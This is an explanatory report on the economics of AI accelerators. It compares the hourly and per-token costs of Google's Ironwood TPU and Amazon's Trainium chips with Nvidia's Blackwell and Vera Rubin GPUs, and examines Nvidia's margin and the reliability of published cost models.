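# The cost of running Google TPUs and Amazon Trainium compared with Nvidia GPUs

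## What the cost of an AI chip includes, and how much of it is Nvidia's margin

AI accelerators are processors for the large matrix multiplications that make up most of the work of training neural networks and running them afterwards (inference). Nvidia is the dominant supplier. Its accelerators are called graphics processing units (GPUs), and their generations include Hopper (the H100), Blackwell (the GB200 and GB300) and, since August 2026, Vera Rubin. Google has designed its own accelerator, the tensor processing unit (TPU), for about a decade, and most public cost estimates concern the seventh generation, Ironwood. Amazon's line is Trainium. Both companies still depend on Nvidia. In August, Nvidia announced on its *Q2 2027 Earnings Call* (2026) that Amazon's cloud arm, AWS, would deploy another 2 million GPUs by mid-2028.

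How an outside AI lab gets chips depends on who makes them. Nvidia sells hardware but runs no cloud, so a lab either buys GPUs or rents them from a company that has bought them. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, gets Nvidia capacity through cloud providers, according to TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA Reports Q3 2026 Earnings of $115.8 Billion*. Amazon rents out Trainium through AWS. Google has rented out TPUs since 2018 and now sells them too. *TPUv7* (Patel, Xie and Nishball, 2025) describes a deal for a million Ironwood TPUs in which Anthropic buys 400,000 as finished racks from Broadcom, Google's partner in designing the TPU, and rents the other 600,000 from Google Cloud.

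At the top end, the product is a whole rack of chips, so the price of a bare chip is a poor guide to the cost of a system. Nvidia's GB200 NVL72 connects 72 GPUs so that they can work almost as one machine. *Vera Rubin* (Chu, Patel and Nishball, 2026) lists Amazon's Trainium 3 servers and Google's TPUs among its rivals at that scale.

### Building up the hourly cost

Analysts compare accelerators by total cost of ownership (TCO). SemiAnalysis, the research firm behind most public estimates in this field, defines TCO in its glossary entry *Total cost of ownership* as the full estimated cost of providing and operating computing equipment over its useful life. Dividing a chip's TCO by the hours in that life gives dollars per chip-hour.

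The largest cost is the hardware. *H100 vs GB200 NVL72 Training Benchmarks* (Patel and Nishball, August 2025) put the price of a GB200 rack at $3.1 million for a typical hyperscaler (one of the few largest cloud companies). Networking, storage and other equipment brought the total to $3.9 million, or about $54,000 per GPU. *AI Value Capture* (Nishball, Patel and Cheang, 2026) found that smaller GPU-rental firms pay 94% more than hyperscalers for networking, but that this adds only 10% to the capital cost of a complete system, which implies that networking is roughly a tenth of a hyperscaler's capital cost.

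The hourly cost also depends on how long the owner expects to use the hardware. Patel, Xie and Nishball give a GPU cluster a useful and economic life of four to five years. Over four years of continuous running, $54,000 comes to $1.55 an hour, and over five years it comes to $1.24. The owner also has to pay interest on the money or give up the return it could earn elsewhere. The table treats the $54,000 as a loan repaid in equal yearly instalments and assumes the hardware has no resale value at the end.

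| Useful life | No interest | 5% a year | 10% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | $2.06 | $2.27 | $2.49 |
| 4 years | $1.55 | $1.74 | $1.95 |
| 5 years | $1.24 | $1.43 | $1.63 |
| 6 years | $1.03 | $1.22 | $1.42 |

Depending on the assumptions, the same rack costs between $1.03 and $2.49 per GPU-hour, excluding the cost of running it. That range is wider than several of the reported cost gaps between rival chips.

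The cost also includes the building, power and upkeep. A GB200 chip draws 1,200 watts, so at an assumed 8 cents per kilowatt-hour it uses about 10 cents of electricity an hour, and the rest of the server and the cooling add to that. *Rearchitecting Datacenter Lifecycle for AI* (Stojkovic, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) attributes the high cost of owning AI data centers to dense power consumption, cooling and frequent hardware upgrades. Repairs, spare machines and idle time also add to the cost. For example, a chip that costs $1.84 an hour but works only 80% of the time costs $2.30 per working hour.

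*Vera Rubin NVL72 vs GB200 NVL72* (Ibarra, Shan and Nishball, 2026) estimated in July 2026 that a GB200 costs the company that owns and operates it $1.84 an hour, compared with $2.36 for the GB300 and $3.57 for Vera Rubin. In the table, the GB200's hardware alone costs more than $1.84 an hour with a three-year life, or with a four-year life at 10% interest. Unless the rack has become cheaper since 2025, the estimate therefore implies a longer life, or a four-year life at a lower interest rate.

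It also seems inconsistent with SemiAnalysis's earlier work. Patel and Nishball used $1.42 an hour for the H100 and put the GB200's TCO at about 1.6 times that, or roughly $2.27. Eleven months later, the estimate for the same product was 19% lower. Assuming a five-year life instead of a four-year one, at 5% interest, would take off 18% by itself. SemiAnalysis's *AI Cloud TCO Model*, the commercial spreadsheet behind these numbers, lets subscribers change the depreciation period, operating lifetime, mix of debt and equity, repair costs and tax. The modelled hourly TCOs of two chips are therefore comparable only if the modeller treated both chips alike.

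### From hours to useful work

A cheap hour is worth little if the chip gets little done in it. Vera Rubin costs nearly twice as much per hour as the GB200, yet on early results from the cloud company CoreWeave, Ibarra and colleagues found it cheaper per token at every speed they compared. (A token is a word or a piece of one, the unit in which language models read and write.) Two formulas turn hourly cost into the cost of work. For training:

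**Cost per effective FLOP = hourly cost ÷ (peak FLOP per second × MFU × 3,600)**

A FLOP is one arithmetic operation on floating-point numbers. MFU, or model FLOP utilization, is the rate of useful model computation during a training run as a share of the chip's advertised peak rate. The 3,600 is the number of seconds in an hour.

The H100's advertised rate for 16-bit arithmetic is about 0.99 × 10^15 FLOP per second. Patel and Nishball report that better Nvidia software alone raised MFU, the share of that rate that goes to useful computation, from 34% to 54% during 2024 when training a GPT-3-sized model on 128 H100s. At $1.42 an hour per H100, this cut the cost of 10^18 useful FLOP from $1.17 to $0.74. Those runs followed Nvidia's own benchmarking scripts, so 54% is probably optimistic. Meta reached 41% training Llama 3 405B on 16,000 H100s, and Patel, Xie and Nishball suggest 30% as a rule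 of thumb for training on Nvidia GPUs.

Part of the shortfall is real waste, as chips wait for data from memory or from each other. Another part comes from how vendors calculate the peak rate, which is the number of operations per clock cycle times the number of cycles per second. Nvidia's and AMD's chips raise and lower their clock speed according to power draw and heat. According to the same analysts, both companies calculate the advertised peak from the highest clock speed the chip could possibly reach, even if it reaches that speed only intermittently. Under sustained heavy load, the chip cannot draw enough power to hold that speed.

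The analysts support this with tests that only multiplied matrices, using matrix shapes chosen for high throughput rather than realism. Hopper chips reached about 80% of their advertised peak, Blackwell chips between 70% and 80%, and AMD's MI300 series between 50% and 70%. Testing with matrices full of zeros inflates the results further, because transistors that don't switch use less power.

Patel and colleagues expect the stated peak performance of TPUs to be more realistic because for years Google built the chips for its own use and had no need to impress customers. This is plausible, but it is weaker evidence than a measurement, and the incentive changes once Google starts selling them.

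An overstated peak doesn't change the formula's result if the MFU was measured in a real run on the same chip. If the vendor overstates the peak by 25%, the measured MFU is proportionally lower, and the product of the two stays the same. A high MFU may therefore mean only that the vendor stated a conservative peak. Comparisons become misleading when they apply one MFU, say 40%, to two chips whose peaks are overstated by different amounts, or when they rank chips by dollars per advertised FLOP.

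For inference the second formula applies:

**Cost per million tokens = hourly cost ÷ millions of tokens per hour**

Signal65's *From Dense to Mixture of Experts* gives the same calculation, but the token rate must be measured at a stated interactivity, the speed at which each user receives tokens. Chips that serve each user faster usually produce fewer tokens in total.

The token rate can outweigh every other factor in the cost per token. Nishball and colleagues show that the B300, a Blackwell chip, produces about 1,000 tokens per second without three software optimizations and about 14,000 with them. If the chip cost $2 an hour, a million tokens would cost 56 cents without the optimizations and 4 cents with them.

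### Internal and external TCO

The hourly cost in the numerator of both formulas depends on who is paying. SemiAnalysis' *Internal vs external TCO* distinguishes the cost to the company that designs and operates a chip from the cost to a third party that buys or rents it, which includes the supplier's margin. For Ironwood, SemiAnalysis puts the internal cost at about $1.03 per chip-hour and the external cost higher. The internal figure is relevant to what Google spends to serve its own Gemini models, and the external figure to whether a customer should choose TPUs over Nvidia GPUs. The difference between the two shows how far Google could cut its prices.

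Neither figure is the true cost of a TPU. The internal figure includes Broadcom's profit, because Google buys the chips through Broadcom, and it leaves out the rental income Google gives up by using them itself. While outside demand exceeds supply, every TPU that Google keeps for Gemini is one it cannot rent to Anthropic, so an economist would charge Gemini the rental price. The external figure is negotiated, and a customer who orders a million chips will pay less per chip than one who orders a thousand.

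Nvidia's GPUs have only an external TCO, which is the cost to a buyer. The $1.84 for a GB200 is the owner's cost. A lab that rents the same GPU pays the cloud company's margin as well as Nvidia's, so comparing a rented TPU with an owned GPU understates the TPU's advantage for a lab that would have to rent either.

### Nvidia's margin and the "Nvidia tax"

Gross margin is the share of revenue left after the direct cost of the goods sold, which includes wafers, memory, packaging and assembly. On November 17, 2026, Nvidia reported a gross margin of 74.8% for the third quarter of its fiscal 2027, which ended in October, up from 73.4% a year earlier. The margins for the first two quarters of the fiscal year were 74.9% and 75.0%. These figures cover the whole company, but data center sales made up 93% of revenue in the latest quarter, so they reflect the margin on AI hardware fairly well.

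Nvidia expects a margin of 71% to 72% next quarter, according to the outlook reprinted by TechPowerUp. Colette Kress, the chief financial officer, gave the same range in August and blamed memory prices, which had risen more than the company expected. She called that range the low point and forecast 72% to 73% for fiscal 2028, once Nvidia's price increases take effect in that year's first quarter. Shilov (2026), in *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion*, also links the revised pricing for fiscal 2028 to rising costs.

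Price equals direct cost divided by one minus the margin, so at a 75% margin, an item that costs Nvidia $25 sells for $100, or four times its cost. At 71.5%, the multiple is 3.5. Customers gain nothing from the lower margin, because it comes from direct cost rising from $25 to $28.50 on a $100 sale, and a price increase is coming. More expensive memory also raises the cost of TPUs and Trainium, but Nvidia's customers can pay several times the increase. Nishball and colleagues write that Nvidia bundled the GB300's memory into the board and marked it up at the same margin of about 75%, so each extra dollar of memory cost would add $4 to the price if Nvidia held its margin.

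People in the industry call the part of a buyer's compute bill that is Nvidia's gross profit the "Nvidia tax". A company with its own chip cannot keep the whole 75% margin, because the margin applies only to what Nvidia sells, and some of it covers work that somebody has to pay for anyway.

Nvidia's total operating expenses, including research, were $9.2 billion last quarter, only 8% of revenue. A rival with the same expenses and a tenth of the sales would spend about 80% of its revenue on them, so a chip program has to be very large before its design cost per chip is low.

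Patel and colleagues say that Google also pays Broadcom a "hefty margin" on the silicon, the largest component of a TPU system's cost. They say this is well below Nvidia's margin, which Nvidia earns on the entire system, including the processors, switches and cables.

On the August call, Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, put the cost of a one-gigawatt data center at $60 billion and Nvidia's revenue opportunity at $40 billion of that with Vera Rubin. This two-thirds share is probably high, since it counts products that some customers will not buy. At a 75% margin, the $40 billion of equipment has a direct cost of $10 billion. As a rough estimate, a company that could get equivalent equipment at that price would pay $30 billion for the whole site and save half. If, more realistically, research and partners' margins double the direct cost, the equipment costs $20 billion, the site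 costs $40 billion, and the saving is a third.

Those are construction costs. A yearly total cost of ownership (TCO) can be estimated by spreading the equipment cost over five years and adding about $0.7 billion a year for electricity at 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, leaving out interest and staff. If what the other $20 billion buys also lasts five years, Nvidia's equipment makes up 63% of the yearly cost, and the company with its own chip saves 31%. If that $20 billion goes mostly to buildings and is spread over fifteen years, the equipment's share rises to 80% and the saving to 40%. Nvidia's equity investments in some of its largest customers would reduce the saving for those customers.

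All of this assumes that the replacement does as much useful work per hour as the Nvidia system. If a rack costs a third less but also does a third less work, the cost per unit of work is the same.

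## What cost models estimate for TPUs and Trainium

### Google's Ironwood

*TPUv7*, published by Patel and colleagues in November 2025, gives the most detailed public estimates of TPU costs. It puts Google's internal total cost of ownership for an Ironwood chip about 44% below that of a GB200. Patel and colleagues estimate that outside customers save less, with a rented Ironwood costing up to 30% less per hour than a GB200 and 41% less than a GB300. They also estimate that Anthropic pays Google Cloud $1.60 per TPU-hour.

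The other hourly costs can be calculated from these ratios. If $1.60 is 41% less than a GB300 costs, the GB300 costs about $2.71. If it is 30% less than a GB200 costs, the GB200 costs about $2.29, and Google's own cost for Ironwood, 44% below the GB200's, is about $1.28.

The headline claim is that Anthropic's cost per effective FLOP is 52% lower on Ironwood than on a GB300. It can be rebuilt from three ratios:

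- **Price.** Ironwood costs 0.59 times as much per hour.
- **Peak rate.** Ibarra, Quilici and Shan (2026), in *TPU Inference Externalization Full Steam Ahead*, give a peak of 42.5 × 10^18 8-bit FLOP per second for a full pod of 9,216 Ironwood chips. That is 4.61 PFLOP per second each, against about 5 for a GB300, or 0.92 times as much.
- **MFU.** Patel and colleagues assume that Anthropic reaches 40% on TPUs, and they use 30% for the GB300.

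**Relative cost per effective FLOP = 0.59 ÷ (0.92 × 0.40 ÷ 0.30) = 0.48**

If both chips run at the same MFU, Ironwood's relative cost is the hourly cost ratio divided by the peak throughput ratio, or 0.59 ÷ 0.92 = 0.64, so the saving falls from 52% to 36%. With the GB300 at 30% MFU, Ironwood breaks even at about 19% MFU (30% × 0.59 ÷ 0.92). Google's own hourly cost is 0.47 times the GB300's, which gives a saving of 62% at 40% MFU and a break-even MFU of 15%. The table keeps the GB300 at 30% MFU and varies Ironwood's.

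| Ironwood MFU | Anthropic's saving, at $1.60 an hour | Google's saving, at $1.28 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 4% | 23% |
| 30% | 36% | 49% |
| 40% | 52% | 62% |
| 50% | 62% | 69% |

Patel and colleagues assume a higher MFU on TPUs for two reasons. Anthropic employs former Google compiler experts and can write its own kernels, the low-level programs that run on the chip. They also think Google's stated peak is more realistic than Nvidia's. The second reason could account for the whole difference. Blackwell chips reached 70% to 80% of peak in matrix tests, so an MFU of 30% is about 40% of the speed they can sustain. If Ironwood can sustain its full stated peak, equally good software would reach an MFU of 40% on it. If it can't, Anthropic's engineers would need to write better software to reach 40%.

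Using the GB300 as the baseline also makes the saving look larger. The GB300 has about the same peak rate as the GB200 for 8-bit and 16-bit training, and its higher price buys more memory and faster 4-bit arithmetic. Anthropic's saving against a GB200 at $2.29 is about 24% at equal MFU and 43% with the assumed advantage.

Some labs also pay less than these figures for Nvidia hardware. Patel and colleagues estimate that OpenAI saved about 30% on its entire Nvidia fleet before it deployed any TPUs, because Nvidia prefers to invest in its big customers rather than cut prices. A 30% discount would lower the GB200's price to $1.60 an hour, the same as Anthropic's estimated TPU price. For a lab with that discount, TPUs would be cheaper per effective FLOP only if it got a higher MFU from them.

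### How solid is the $1.60?

The $1.60 is at the low end of the prices SemiAnalysis had heard. Patel and colleagues expected Google to give Anthropic a good price because it was placing a huge order and could give useful feedback on future chips. They value the rental part of the deal, 600,000 chips, at $42 billion. That is $70,000 per chip, or almost exactly five years at $1.60 an hour. Google Cloud's backlog of signed contracts grew by $49 billion that quarter, and the rental deal would account for most of that growth, which gives the estimate some support from a published number. But the hourly price depends heavily on the length of the contract. Spread over four years, the same $42 billion comes to $2.00 an hour, which would cut the saving against the GB300 at equal MFU from 36% to 20%.

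Smaller customers will probably get worse terms. The previous TPU, the v6e, listed at $2.70 per chip-hour, but Patel and colleagues say that no major customer pays anywhere near that. TBPN Digest's *Dylan Patel on Google's TPU going external* (2025) puts the outside market at roughly ten sophisticated customers. It also notes that TPUs need custom racks three times the standard width, which a buyer with its own data center has to make room for.

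SemiAnalysis has since lowered its estimates. In September 2026 Ibarra and colleagues used $1.03 an hour for Google's internal TCO, 20% below the $1.28 implied in 2025. In July 2026 SemiAnalysis put the GB200 at $1.86 an hour, 19% below the implied $2.29 and two cents above the estimate in its Vera Rubin comparison. Google's internal TCO is now about 45% below the GB200's, almost the same gap as before. A change in a shared assumption, such as a longer useful life for both chips, could explain this. The ratio is probably more reliable than either dollar figure, because errors that affect both estimates by the same percentage cancel out.

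For labs that buy TPUs instead of renting them, the 2026 article's performance-per-dollar results imply an hourly cost of about $1.21, 35% less than the GB200's. The $1.60 figure includes Google Cloud's rental margin, which a buyer doesn't pay because it runs the chips itself.

### Trainium2: weak on arithmetic, cheaper on memory

Google's Ironwood nearly matches Nvidia's Blackwell chip for chip. Amazon's Trainium2 is far behind, and the argument for it depends on memory bandwidth, the speed at which a chip reads its own memory. Ontiveros, Patel and colleagues (2025), in *Amazon's AI Resurgence*, list 667 trillion floating-point operations (FLOP) per second for Trainium2 in 16-bit arithmetic, against 2,500 trillion for the Blackwell-based GB200. The GB200 has 3.75 times the arithmetic speed but only about 2.75 times the bandwidth, at 8 terabytes per second against 2.9. They conclude that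 the GB200 costs much less per effective training FLOP, while Trainium2 is highly competitive on cost per unit of bandwidth and per token.

Trainium2 can cost more than the GB200 per FLOP and less per unit of bandwidth only within a certain range of hourly costs. It has 27% of the GB200's FLOP rate and 36% of its bandwidth, so at equal MFU its hourly cost must be between 27% and 36% of the GB200's. With the GB200 at $2.29 an hour, that range is $0.61 to $0.83. At $0.70, for example, Trainium2 would cost 15% more per FLOP and 16% less per unit of bandwidth. Even at $0.61, its bandwidth would be only 26% cheaper. If Trainium2 had a lower MFU than the GB200, the range would start below $0.61.

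Memory bandwidth matters most when a model is generating text. For each new token, the chip reads the model's weights from memory and does little arithmetic on each byte. In training, the chip processes many tokens together, so each read supports much more arithmetic. *Amazon's AI Self Sufficiency* (Patel, Nishball and Knuhtsen, 2024) calculates that Trainium2 can perform about 226 operations for every byte it reads, compared with 300 to 560 for the TPU v6e, H100 and GB200. Trainium2 therefore has less arithmetic capacity idle during memory reads.

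This suited Anthropic's plans for reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts at a task and training reinforces the ones that score well. Generating those attempts is inference, so inference accounts for a large part of the training bill. Ontiveros and colleagues describe Anthropic as the most aggressive lab in scaling up this kind of training, and say that bandwidth limits its plans more than FLOPs do. Anthropic also heavily influenced the chip's design. Using Trainium2 was still a gamble, and the same analysts called the chip "largely unproven" at the time.

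Trainium2 draws about 500 watts, compared with 1,200 for the GB200, but it uses 15% more power per unit of bandwidth and 56% more per peak FLOP. The saving therefore has to come from the purchase price, and the higher power use is a disadvantage for data centers limited more by power than by budget.

### Trainium3

Amazon released Trainium3 in December 2025. *AWS Trainium3 Deep Dive* (Patel, Nishball and Chu, 2025) reports that it has 144 gigabytes of memory, up from 96, and 70% more bandwidth than Trainium2. Its 8-bit compute rate doubled, and *Amazon launches Trainium3 AI accelerator* (Tom's Hardware) puts it at 2,517 TFLOP per second. Its 16-bit rate did not change. AWS advertises larger gains of 4.4 times the performance and 3.9 times the bandwidth, according to *AWS Challenges GPUs with Trainium3* (Jander, 2025). Those multiples are consistent with a comparison of whole systems rather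 than single chips, since the largest Trainium3 system has 144 chips and the largest Trainium2 system has 64.

The table shows the hourly cost, as a percentage of the GB200's, below which each Amazon chip is cheaper per unit of a given resource. It compares peak rates, so it assumes equal utilization.

| | Trainium2 | Trainium3 | GB200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit TFLOP per second | 667 | 667 | 2,500 |
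| 8-bit TFLOP per second | about 1,300 | 2,517 | about 5,000 |
| Bandwidth, terabytes per second | 2.9 | 4.9 | 8.0 |
| Cheaper per 16-bit FLOP below | 27% | 27% | |
| Cheaper per 8-bit FLOP below | 26% | 50% | |
| Cheaper per unit of bandwidth below | 36% | 61% | |

If the GB200 costs $1.86 an hour, Trainium3 has to cost less than $0.94 an hour to be the cheaper chip for 8-bit training, and less than $0.50 for 16-bit training. Which limit applies depends on the customer's skill. Patel and colleagues say that Anthropic can train in 8-bit formats, while the average team knows only how to train in 16-bit.

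For 16-bit arithmetic with its standard software for PyTorch, the most widely used AI programming framework, AWS claims an MFU of 43% on ordinary dense models. It claims 20% to 30% on mixture-of-experts models, which use only a few of their many sub-networks for each token. With hand-written kernels, AWS claims about 60% on dense models and at least 40% on mixture-of-experts models. These percentages are higher than the 30% rule of thumb for Nvidia, but Trainium3 has a much lower peak speed. At 60% MFU it delivers 400 useful TFLOP per second, while a GB200 at 30% delivers 750. Trainium3 is then cheaper for the same work if its hourly price is less than 53% of the GB200's. If Trainium3 reaches only 40% MFU, the threshold drops to 36%.

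Amazon keeps Trainium's hourly cost down partly by limiting how much its suppliers earn. Alchip does much of the physical design work on Trainium3, but Amazon's design subsidiary, Annapurna, buys the components for most of the chips itself, which leaves Alchip with less revenue. Patel and colleagues say that Marvell, which designed Trainium2, and Alchip together earn much less profit from Trainium than Broadcom earns from its custom-chip deals.

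Amazon also receives warrants, which are rights to buy shares at a fixed price, when it buys enough from certain suppliers. Patel and colleagues estimate that the warrants from Astera Labs, which makes switches and signal boosters, amount to a discount of about 23%. The warrants from the cable maker Credo became worth more than the purchases Amazon had to make to earn them. These gains depend on the suppliers' share prices, so Amazon can't count on repeating them.

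Trainium can also save on cooling. Patel and colleagues expected most Trainium3 chips deployed in 2026 to go into air-cooled racks, which fit the standard buildings Amazon has built for years. They argue that many liquid-cooled sites need chillers on the hottest days, which raises peak power demand from about 1.2 watts to 1.5 watts for every watt that reaches the computers. On a 120-megawatt grid connection, this would leave 80 megawatts for computing instead of 100.

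SemiAnalysis's TCO figures for Trainium3 are behind a paywall, and public estimates are limited. Jander quotes Blayne Curtis, an analyst at the investment bank Jefferies, who found the chip roughly in line with Nvidia's older H200 on FLOPs per watt but had no data on token rates. Digital Applied (2026) cites one analyst's estimate that Trainium3's TCO is about 50% lower than Blackwell's at rack level. This estimate seems too optimistic. Amazon's system has 144 chips and Nvidia's has 72, so half the cost per system means a quarter of the cost per chip, or about $0.47 an hour against $1.86 for a GB200. At the same GB200 cost, the range for Trainium2 is $0.50 to $0.67, so Trainium3 would have to be cheaper than Trainium2 even though it uses a newer manufacturing process and has 50% more memory.

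### How far to trust the models

SemiAnalysis bases its cost estimates on bills of materials, which list every part in a system with its quantity and price. It estimates many of those prices because Google, Amazon and their suppliers keep the contract terms private. It sells the full model to hyperscalers, smaller cloud companies and their financial backers. Outsiders can test whether the published numbers are consistent, as in the reconstruction above, but they can't check the inputs.

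The estimates are still worth taking seriously, because clients who buy these chips know what they pay and would notice large errors. SemiAnalysis also says it reported Anthropic's order for a million TPUs a month before the companies confirmed it, which suggests good sources in the supply chain. But that is evidence about volumes, and the firm's price estimates could still be wrong. The published articles also contain slips. For example, the Trainium2 analysis lists the GB200's FLOP advantage as 3.85 times, when its own figures give 3.75.

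The best independent comparison, from the research group Epoch AI, divides each chip's peak performance, adjusted for number format, by its purchase price. Per dollar, a TPU v6e delivers 5.88 times the performance of an H100 at its 2025 price, Trainium2 4.38 times, a GB300 2.33 times and a GB200 1.76 times. The TPU estimates draw on a bill-of-materials model, Broadcom's earnings commentary and press reports, and Epoch AI warns that its figures often carry significant uncertainty.

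Epoch AI and SemiAnalysis seem to disagree about Trainium2, probably because they count different costs. By Epoch AI's figures, it delivers 2.5 times as much peak performance per dollar as the GB200, whereas SemiAnalysis finds that it delivers fewer training FLOPs per dollar. Epoch AI's ratios imply a price of about $4,000 for a Trainium2 chip and $37,000 for a GB200, so the Amazon chip costs 11% as much. SemiAnalysis's conclusions imply that it costs 27% to 36% as much per hour. It takes almost four Trainium2 chips to match the peak rate of one GB200, and each needs its share of servers, cables, power and building, which Epoch AI leaves out. Epoch AI also prices Google's and Amazon's chips at what the two companies pay their suppliers, and acknowledges that this makes them look cheaper than they would be for an outside buyer.

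The much-repeated claim that Google has an 80% cost advantage appeared in VentureBeat in April 2025. The article cites "industry conversations and analysis" suggesting that Google gets its computing power for about 20% of what buyers of high-end Nvidia GPUs pay. To support this, it says a GPU might cost Nvidia $3,000 to $5,000 to make and sells for $20,000 to $35,000 or more. That comparison measures Nvidia's markup, but it gives no figure for what Google pays for a TPU and leaves out Broadcom's margin.

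Even so, 80% is close to Epoch AI's result for one pair of chips. The table gives the estimates as savings per unit of peak performance so that they can be compared.

| Source | Comparison | Cost counted | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| VentureBeat | TPUs and high-end Nvidia GPUs | Chip | about 80% |
| Epoch AI | TPU v6e and H100 | Chip | 83% |
| Epoch AI | TPU v6e and GB300 | Chip | 60% |
| Patel and colleagues | Ironwood and GB300, for Google | Full TCO | 49% |
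| Patel and colleagues | Ironwood and GB200, for Google | Full TCO | 39% |
| Patel and colleagues | Ironwood and GB200, for Anthropic | Full TCO | 24% |

Much of the drop from 83% to 60% comes from comparing against a newer Nvidia chip instead of the H100. Counting the cost of the whole system reduces the saving further. If chips make up 60% of an Nvidia system's total cost of ownership, and a rival's chips cost 80% less for the same performance while everything else costs the same, the total falls by 48%.

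## What benchmarks measure per token

An inference benchmark measures how many tokens a chip handles per second. Converting this rate into a cost per token requires an hourly cost, which comes from a cost model or a price list, so the cost per token can change even when the measured speed stays the same. SemiAnalysis' *Agentic Inference Costs*, for example, bases its prices on a July 2026 market survey and the firm's own total cost of ownership (TCO) model.

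Most public results for TPUs and Trainium come from InferenceX, an open-source benchmark that SemiAnalysis runs. The firm supplies both the token rate and the hourly cost, so an error in its cost model would affect every result.

### Ironwood against Blackwell

In September 2026, Ibarra and colleagues published the first third-party inference results for Ironwood. They ran Qwen3.5 397B, an open-weight model, in 8-bit (FP8) arithmetic with 8,000-token prompts and 1,000-token answers. They compared Ironwood with Nvidia's B200 and B300, Blackwell chips in eight-GPU servers rather than 72-GPU racks. The TPU software, TorchTPU, was still in private beta.

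Each system processed prompts and generated answers on the same chips, rather than using separate chips for the two stages. None used speculative decoding, in which a small model predicts several tokens ahead and the main model checks them in one pass. Leaving out both optimizations made the comparison even, but the costs are higher than a well-tuned service would pay.

| Cost per million tokens | Ironwood | B200 | B300 |
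|---|---|---|---|
| At 20 tokens per second per user | $0.036 | $0.054 | $0.070 |
| At 100 tokens per second per user | $0.181 | $0.222 | $0.276 |
| At a median response time of 20 seconds | $0.098 | $0.106 | $0.132 |

The costs at 20 tokens per second are calculated from the published token rates and cost ratios. At that speed, each system handled 256 requests at once, and Ironwood reached its highest throughput of 9,364 tokens per second per chip, about 5% more than either Nvidia chip. Because it also cost less per hour, Ironwood produced 50% more tokens per dollar than the B200 and 96% more than the B300.

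However, users waited 5.4 seconds on average for the first token, compared with 3.75 on the B200 and 2.4 on the B300. A service that has to start answering within three seconds could use this setting only on the B300.

At 100 tokens per second per user, the published costs imply that Ironwood handles about 14% fewer tokens per second than the B200 and 18% fewer than the B300. It is cheaper per token at that speed only because it costs less per hour. Ibarra and colleagues also found that the B200 was cheaper in a small range around a 30-second median response time.

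These costs look very low partly because the token count includes prompt tokens as well as output tokens. There are eight prompt tokens for every output token, so $0.181 per million total tokens is about $1.63 per million output tokens.

### How much depends on the hourly cost

SemiAnalysis gives Ironwood's lead over the B200 at 20 tokens per second on two cost bases. The lead is 50.4% at the cost to an outside buyer and 76.7% at Google's internal cost of $1.03 an hour. The token rates are identical in both cases, so the two leads reveal what the buyer's cost must be:

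**$1.03 × 1.767 ÷ 1.504 = $1.21 an hour**

That is the cost to a lab that buys TPUs and runs them itself. The table shows Ironwood's lead in tokens per dollar recalculated at that cost, at Google's own cost, and at the $1.60 an hour that Patel and colleagues estimated for Anthropic's rented TPUs in 2025.

| Ironwood's hourly cost | Against B200, 20 tokens/s | Against B200, 100 tokens/s | Against B300, 20 tokens/s | Against B300, 100 tokens/s |
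|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1.03 (Google's own) | +77% | +44% | +130% | +79% |
| $1.21 (buying) | +50% | +23% | +96% | +52% |
| $1.60 (renting) | +14% | −7% | +48% | +15% |

If Ironwood costs $1.60 an hour, its 50% lead over the B200 shrinks to 14%. At 100 tokens per second per user, it costs about $0.239 per million tokens, slightly more than the B200's $0.222. To match the B200's cost per token, Ironwood would have to cost $1.48 an hour at that speed, or $1.82 an hour at 20 tokens per second per user.

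The rental comparison puts Ironwood at a disadvantage because it compares the price of renting a TPU with the cost of owning a GPU. By the same arithmetic, the B200's hourly cost in these results is about $1.73, which excludes a cloud company's margin. Renting raises Ironwood's hourly cost by 32%, from $1.21 to $1.60. If renting raised the B200's cost by the same percentage, Ironwood's lead would return to 50%.

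Google's internal cost is also uncertain. SemiAnalysis's 2025 estimates imply a higher figure of about $1.28, which would cut Google's lead over the B200 at 20 tokens per second from 77% to 42%. But if the figure for the B200's cost is also too low by a similar percentage, the lead would stay close to 77%.

### FP4 and disaggregated serving

In September, Nvidia still had the advantage in two common setups. The first was 4-bit arithmetic (FP4), which Blackwell supports in hardware and Ironwood does not. Storing each number in 4 bits instead of 8 (FP8) halves the data a chip has to read, and Blackwell also does 4-bit arithmetic faster. Ibarra and colleagues put Nvidia ahead when its chips run in FP4, though this somewhat lowers the quality of the model's answers. How much that matters depends on the task, so FP4 and FP8 tokens aren't quite equivalent.

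Nvidia's other advantage was disaggregated serving, which runs prompt processing and token generation on separate groups of chips. Prompt processing needs a lot of arithmetic and generation needs a lot of memory bandwidth, so an operator can tune each group separately. At middle latencies, a GB300 NVL72 rack with disaggregated serving delivered about 30% more tokens per dollar than Ironwood without it. The two were close at low and high latencies. That comparison used Google's internal cost, and at the $1.21 an outside buyer pays, the 30% lead grows to about 53%.

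The gap came from software. Google had used disaggregated serving for Gemini for years but had spent only a couple of months preparing a version for customers.

By November, Ironwood had caught up on at least one model. *The Iron(wood) Throne* (Shan, Ibarra and Quilici, 2026) reports tests of it on AgentX, the part of InferenceX that replays real coding-agent sessions. A session can run to hundreds of turns, and each new prompt repeats most of the previous one. The system saves time by keeping its intermediate results for the repeated text in the KV cache. Memory capacity and fast access to that cache therefore matter more than in the September test, whose prompts shared no text.

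| Model | Ironwood's tokens per dollar |
|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 (FP8) | Ahead of GB300 in FP8 at every speed, level with GB300 in FP4 |
| GLM-5.2 (FP8) | 1.2 to 2.7 times those of the B200, B300 and AMD's MI355X; behind Nvidia in FP4 |
| Kimi K3 (4-bit weights) | Competitive with GB300 NVL72; 1.15 to 2.5 times those of the GB200, B200, B300 and MI355X |
| Muse Spark Open (4-bit weights) | Competitive |

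The Qwen3.5 result used disaggregated serving. Nvidia responded by having engineers work nights and weekends to improve its own result. Shan and colleagues report that Nvidia's first new GB300 submission, in FP4, was still 1.64 times worse per dollar than Ironwood in FP8 across most of the range. This is hard to reconcile with their description of the two as level, so the size of Ironwood's lead is unclear. They expect Nvidia could regain a slight lead in FP4 with more work, but doubt it can do so in FP8 on some models.

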